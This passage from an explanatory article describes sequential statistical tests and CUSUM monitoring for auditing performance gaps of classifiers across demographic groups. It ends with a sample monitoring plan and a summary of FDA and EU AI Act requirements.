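new λ = λ + 2.22 × z / (1 + sum of all z² so far), where z = d / (1 + λ × d)

The rule keeps the stake between −0.5 and 0.5. The table follows six invented pairs with a fixed stake and with an adaptive one.

| Pair | Smallest group | Largest group | Wealth, stake fixed at 0.5 | Adaptive stake | Wealth, adaptive stake |
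|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Right | 1.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Right | Right | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Wrong | Right | 2.25 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | Right | Wrong | 1.13 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 5 | Wrong | Right | 1.69 | −0.19 | 0.61 |
| 6 | Wrong | Right | 2.53 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

The fixed stake does better here because it is always on the classifier being less accurate for the smallest group, which suits an auditor monitoring for that gap. The adaptive stake can detect a gap in either direction, but its direction depends on the earlier pairs and was briefly wrong after the fourth. Neither result is close to 20. Even if the classifier were wrong about everyone in the smallest group and right about everyone in the largest, the fixed stake would need eight pairs to reach 20 and the adaptive stake nine.

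If the true accuracies are 75% and 90%, the test with a fixed stake of 0.5 needs about 80 pairs on average. Pairing wastes data when one group is much larger, so Chugg and colleagues let the sceptic bet on the average result of everyone from the larger group who has arrived since the last bet. If 20 people arrive from the largest group for each person from the smallest, about 60 people from the smallest group are enough.

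To allow for a tolerance margin, the sceptic subtracts it from each difference and splits her money between two games, one for each direction. The auditor rejects if either half grows by a factor of 40. For the five race groups, the auditor can list the groups, run four games that each compare two neighbours on the list, and reject if the wealth in any game reaches 80.

Another version handles selected cases by giving more weight to people who were less likely to be selected. This would let the lender use its randomly approved applicants, but the auditor has to know or estimate each person's probability of selection, which must be above zero. The rarer the random approvals, the smaller the stakes have to be and the longer the test takes.

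Chugg and colleagues compared their betting test with permutation tests repeated after every batch, using data on credit defaults, US incomes and health insurance. Uncorrected permutation tests had a false positive rate far above the stated level. Permutation tests with the halving correction were slow to detect real gaps, and the betting test usually detected them faster at the same false positive rate.

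### Newer sequential audits

Zhou and colleagues use the same betting idea to search for weak subgroups. Their test checks whether accuracy falls below a fixed floor in any subgroup that makes up at least 5% of cases, and it stays valid even if the auditor picks each new case based on earlier ones. They tried it on software that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The software's output matched human annotations 88% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. With the floor at 83%, an automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories.

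In some of their experiments, Zhou and colleagues reached a conclusion after about 20 observations. An audit of a small demographic group is unlikely to reach one that quickly, because it cannot move to a weaker category when there is little evidence. The smallest race group in the example audit, at 3% of cases, would also fall below Zhou and colleagues' 5% minimum.

The method can also pass a system, but a pass means only that this particular auditor's strategy will not find a weakness. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often passed systems that had a real weakness. The researchers warn against reading a pass as proof that the system works for everyone.

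Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, test the gap against a tolerance margin. Their audit stops when the evidence favours compliance or violation, or when the budget runs out. When the gap was close to the margin, the audit often ended without a verdict. Comparisons of true positive rates again took more data than comparisons of selection rates. Seeing the classifier's scores as well as its decisions sometimes shortened the audit, but an audit of average scores tests a different gap from an audit of decisions. Pitsiorlas and colleagues do not claim an exact error guarantee for their stopping thresholds, so the betting test is safer for an auditor who needs one.

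### Groups below the minimum size

All these methods need a steady supply of people, and some groups have almost none. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) presents an audit framework for medical risk scores, tested on synthetic patients covering 16 diseases and 15 demographic or social attributes. When a group is below a minimum size, the framework flags it instead of testing it and reports how much power a test would have at various group sizes. Roy and colleagues stress that the flag is not evidence of equal performance.

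They also report the smallest gap that the test could reliably detect for each attribute, based on the number of people with the disease in the smallest group. For age, the largest error-rate gap averaged 11 points and was not significant for any disease. The smallest detectable gap was 33 points, so the result is little evidence of whether age matters. It is useful to print the smallest detectable gap beside every non-significant result.

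They also report a less useful number, the measured gap divided by the detectable gap, and call an attribute underpowered if this ratio is below 1. Because the numerator is the measured gap, the ratio is close to observed power, which adds nothing to the p-value. It is therefore unsurprising that the ratio predicted significance better than the measured gap did.

Roy and colleagues did not use the framework to test the largest gaps, which averaged about 70 points and were between combinations of race and insurance. The smallest groups in these and the other combinations had 30 to 45 patients, and the researchers had not set a minimum group size in advance. They report the gaps but do not claim them as findings.

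After release, the framework monitors the gap with a running total called CUSUM. After each window of 1,200 patients, the monitor subtracts the starting gap and a small allowance from the current gap, then adds the result to the total. It resets the total to zero if the total becomes negative, and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. Roy and colleagues made the classifier worse for patients who had Medicaid or no insurance and counted how often the monitor raised an alarm.

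| Alarm threshold | Real changes detected | False alarms | Average delay, in windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 41 of 48 | 59 | 1.5 |
| Medium | 40 of 48 | 27 | 2.5 |
| High | 38 of 48 | 11 | 2.9 |

Of the three simulated populations in the runs, one produced all 27 false alarms at the medium threshold and another produced 7 of the 8 missed changes. An operator who sets the threshold using one hospital's data may therefore get very different error rates at another.

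Unlike the betting test, CUSUM detects only widening of the gap after monitoring starts. If the classifier in the example audit was already 15 points less accurate for the smallest group at release, that gap would be part of the starting level, and CUSUM would not flag it. An auditor following up a non-significant gap needs a test of the gap itself, and can add CUSUM to catch later changes.

### What a monitoring plan contains

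The table sketches a monitoring plan for the example audit that an outsider could enforce, unlike a vague promise to "keep an eye on" a group. It assumes that 300 new cases with known answers and recorded race arrive each month.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Group and metric | Accuracy for the smallest race group compared with the largest |
| Tolerance margin | 10 points, set by the regulator |
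| Minimum number of cases | 100 new people from the smallest group |
| Review date | 12 months after release |
| Trigger | Wealth of 20 in a betting test on new cases, at any time |
| Action | Staff decide this group's cases without the classifier while the auditor looks for the cause |
| Result needed to pass | At the review date, the upper end of the 90% interval for the gap is below 10 points |

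The minimum applies only to passing, since the betting test can raise an alarm after any number of cases. A clean result from 20 people should not end the monitoring. A group that makes up 3% of cases will reach 100 people after about 3,300 cases, or 11 months at the assumed rate. By then the largest group will have about 2,000 people. If the classifier is right for 90% of them, the smallest group passes with up to 13 errors. The probability of passing is 88% if the classifier's true accuracy for the smallest group is also 90%, and less than 1% if it is 75%.

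The plan must also state what happens if the result is still inconclusive at the review date. Otherwise, a developer can leave the gap "under monitoring" for years and benefits from collecting data slowly. A reasonable default is that staff take over the group's cases until the developer has tested enough people, which gives the developer a reason to collect the data.

If the plan covers several groups or error rates, each needs its own row, and the auditor has to decide in advance whether to adjust the triggers for the number of rows. The first action should do little damage if the alarm is false.

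### What regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including diagnostic software. Its main advice on subgroups is in a non-binding draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The draft recommends that developers analyse performance by subgroup when they apply to sell a device, and that they explain why if they lack data on a relevant characteristic. The FDA warns that good results in some subgroups can hide poor results in others, and that poor performance in one subgroup may limit which patients a device can be sold for.

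The FDA also recommends a plan for monitoring performance after release, because changes in patients or diseases can make a device less accurate. But the trade publication MedTech Dive reported that the FDA typically does not require one for devices cleared through the 510(k) route. In this route, the usual one for AI devices, the developer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA may require a plan for new types of device authorised through its De Novo route, or as a condition of premarket approval, the route for the riskiest devices.

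The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finalising it a top priority for the next 12 months, according to Taylor's (2026) *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The agency is still gathering views on how to monitor devices in use. It has asked the public which metrics, data sources and tools to use, according to *How to measure performance for AI enabled medical devices* by the law firm Knobbe, and in August it sought comments on monitoring devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026).

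The EU's AI Act will impose binding duties on the providers of high-risk systems, such as those that score loan applicants. Article 13 will require them to tell users, where appropriate, how well a system performs for the specific groups of people it is meant for. Article 72 will require them to have a monitoring plan and to collect performance data throughout the system's life. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date is for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The Act does not set a minimum group size, a tolerance margin or a statistical test, so a provider could formally comply with Article 72 with a plan that would almost never detect a gap in a group of 12.
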